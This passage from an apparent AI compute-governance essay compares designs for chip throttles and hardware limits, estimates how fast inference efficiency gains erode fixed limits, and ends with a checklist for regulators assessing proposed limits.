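If the regulator in the example could tolerate a total of 20,000 chips at full speed for a while, it can allow the party 15,000 new chips, each running at a third of full speed. If it could tolerate no more than the permitted 10,000, it can allow 5,000 new chips at full speed. Allowing 50,000 new chips at a tenth of full speed makes sense only if the regulator could tolerate a total of 55,000, or if the throttle is extremely hard to defeat.

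Throttling the chips also doesn't require giving owners more of them. The table compares four designs, each with the same 5,000 old and undeclared chips.

| New chips | Usual total | Total if every throttle fails | Total if the regulator tightens every throttle tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 without a throttle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 held to a tenth | 10,000 | 55,000 | 5,500 |
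| 5,000 held to a tenth | 5,500 | 10,000 | 5,050 |
| 5,000 with an adjustable throttle, normally off | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,500 |

The last design is close to what Ma and Forzani want, which is a chip that runs at full speed until there is a reason to slow it. The design wastes no hardware and leaves no latent capacity beyond the permitted total. If full speed also requires a current permit, a smuggled chip slows down once the permit expires, which restores much of the throttle's protection against diversion. But anyone who can withhold permits can then slow a whole country's AI systems, which some governments won't accept.

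Fifty thousand permanently slow chips are safer than fewer fast ones if the throttle is very hard to remove, new chips are likely to go missing one truckload at a time, and the main worry is how fast each agent acts. Even then, 5,000 slow chips would be safer, and the only reason to allow more is that owners want the output.

Unthrottled chips are the better choice when the regulator can count chips well but can't trust the throttle. This is mostly true of large cloud companies today, because their chips are relatively easy to count and nobody has built a tamper-proof throttle. Unthrottled chips also suit an agreement between rival states, each of which would worry that the other could remove its throttles overnight. The choice is less clear when chips are hard to count, because a throttle failure is worst on chips that inspectors can't find.

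### Why both limits have to fall over time

The amount of useful work can still grow under a fixed hardware limit. Better software gets more tokens from the same chip, and better models do the same task with fewer operations or fewer tokens.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated this gain from the prices of running a set of models on standard tests. It found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, partly because chips got cheaper and profit margins shrank. To remove the effect of margins, the paper looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps prices close to cost. It then divided by the fall in hardware prices. On a test of graduate-level science questions, this left a gain of 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

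That figure covers only models that were among the best value when they came out. For all downloadable models on the same test, the adjusted gain disappears. Before any adjustment, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

Estimates from 2026 vary just as much:

- Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall in the cost of a given capability very roughly at 5 to 10 times a year. It warns that the pace may slow, because very small models may never make good agents, and that tests may flatter small models trained to imitate larger ones.
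- Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds a 13-fold annual fall since 2023 across five tests of mathematics, science and games. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year over the same period. Dividing by that leaves a gain of about 8.7 times, some of which probably reflects lower margins.
- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved in a year. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the rate a great deal, though it barely changed the ranking of the models.
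- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues with three based on the cost of training. The result is about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

Tadepalli's figure is probably the best starting point for a hardware limit, because it tries to measure computation rather than money, although three of its four sources concern training. If the useful output of a chip grows by a factor g each year, then:

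limit that keeps output constant after t years = original limit ÷ g^t

The table applies this to the permitted total of 10,000.

| Gain per year | Output under a fixed limit doubles in | Limit needed after one year | Limit needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 21 months | 6,700 | 3,000 |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 4,000 | 640 |
| 3.2 times | 7 months | 3,100 | 310 |
| 7.5 times | 4 months | 1,300 | 24 |

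If progress continues at 2.5 times a year, the regulator would have to cut the total by about a fifth every quarter. After nine months the total would be 5,000, all of which the old and undeclared chips would use. Losing a tenth of the old chips each year would delay this by only about a month. An adjustable throttle on new chips can therefore offset less than a year of progress at this rate, and after that the regulator has to take old chips out of service.

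The number of new chips also matters. After six months the total should be about 6,300, which leaves 1,300 for new chips. 5,000 new chips would have to slow to about a quarter of full speed, which looks feasible for the simulated throttle. 50,000 would have to slow to less than a thirty-seventh of full speed, and the simulation shows no slowdown close to that.

New hardware can also loosen a limit set in FLOP/s. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. The 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity mentioned earlier uses this measure. Arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so inference capacity per FLOP/s rose about 1.8-fold. An owner who kept replacing chips under a fixed FLOP/s limit could gain from both trends, perhaps 4.4-fold a year. That is probably somewhat too high, because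 estimates based on prices already include part of the improvement in hardware. Limiting memory bandwidth as well as FLOP/s would prevent some of the gain from new hardware.

The per-chip cap needs revising separately, because newer models can do the same work with fewer tokens. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million that December. With GPT-5.2, an agent held to a fixed number of tokens per second could have finished the same work almost nine times faster. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so a throttle that restricts hardware rather than tokens would probably have lost less of its effect.

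### Whether a fixed limit really loosens

The newest models complicate this because they use more computation for each task. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the best available model on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Zhu finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling because models that reason at length used more tokens as each token got cheaper. A party that always ran the newest model on a fixed fleet might complete no more tasks each year than the year before, and perhaps fewer, though it would do them better.

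The right trend to guide the revision depends on the danger. If the danger comes from running many copies of a model of a certain ability, the limit has to fall as each copy takes less compute to run. If it comes mainly from the first copies of a much more capable model, a limit on total inference is a weak safeguard however often the regulator revises it.

Tadepalli gives another reason to lower the limit. He models AI systems that do AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Higher efficiency acts like population growth, because the same chips do the work of more researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. He cautions that the 49% is not a probability, and the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. But the result suggests that freezing the number of chips may not be enough. If the hardware shrank as fast as efficiency rose, the effective number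 of AI researchers would stay constant, and in his model progress would eventually slow.

The limits therefore need to be revised by a rule that doesn't require a new negotiation each time. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower its limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if AI systems had something like provable guarantees of safety. An automatic cut each quarter, which the agency could adjust as measurements improved, would give owners some warning. Anyone who wanted a looser limit would also have to make the case for it.

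### Checks for a proposed pair of limits

1. Multiply the per-chip cap by the number of new chips, add the old chips at full rate and an allowance for undeclared ones, and compare the result with the permitted total. Assume that every chip is busy.
2. Confirm that the chip limit covers rented chips, subsidiaries and slow chips, and that nobody can get a fresh allowance by opening another site or company.
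3. Make sure the cap is a fixed rate, and test it on both reading and writing, with small and large batches.
4. Add up the fleet again with every throttle off. If that total is unacceptable, allow fewer chips.
5. Find out what a chip does when it loses contact with the regulator. It should slow down.
6. Look for a date and a formula for lowering both limits, and for a way to apply the cuts to old chips.
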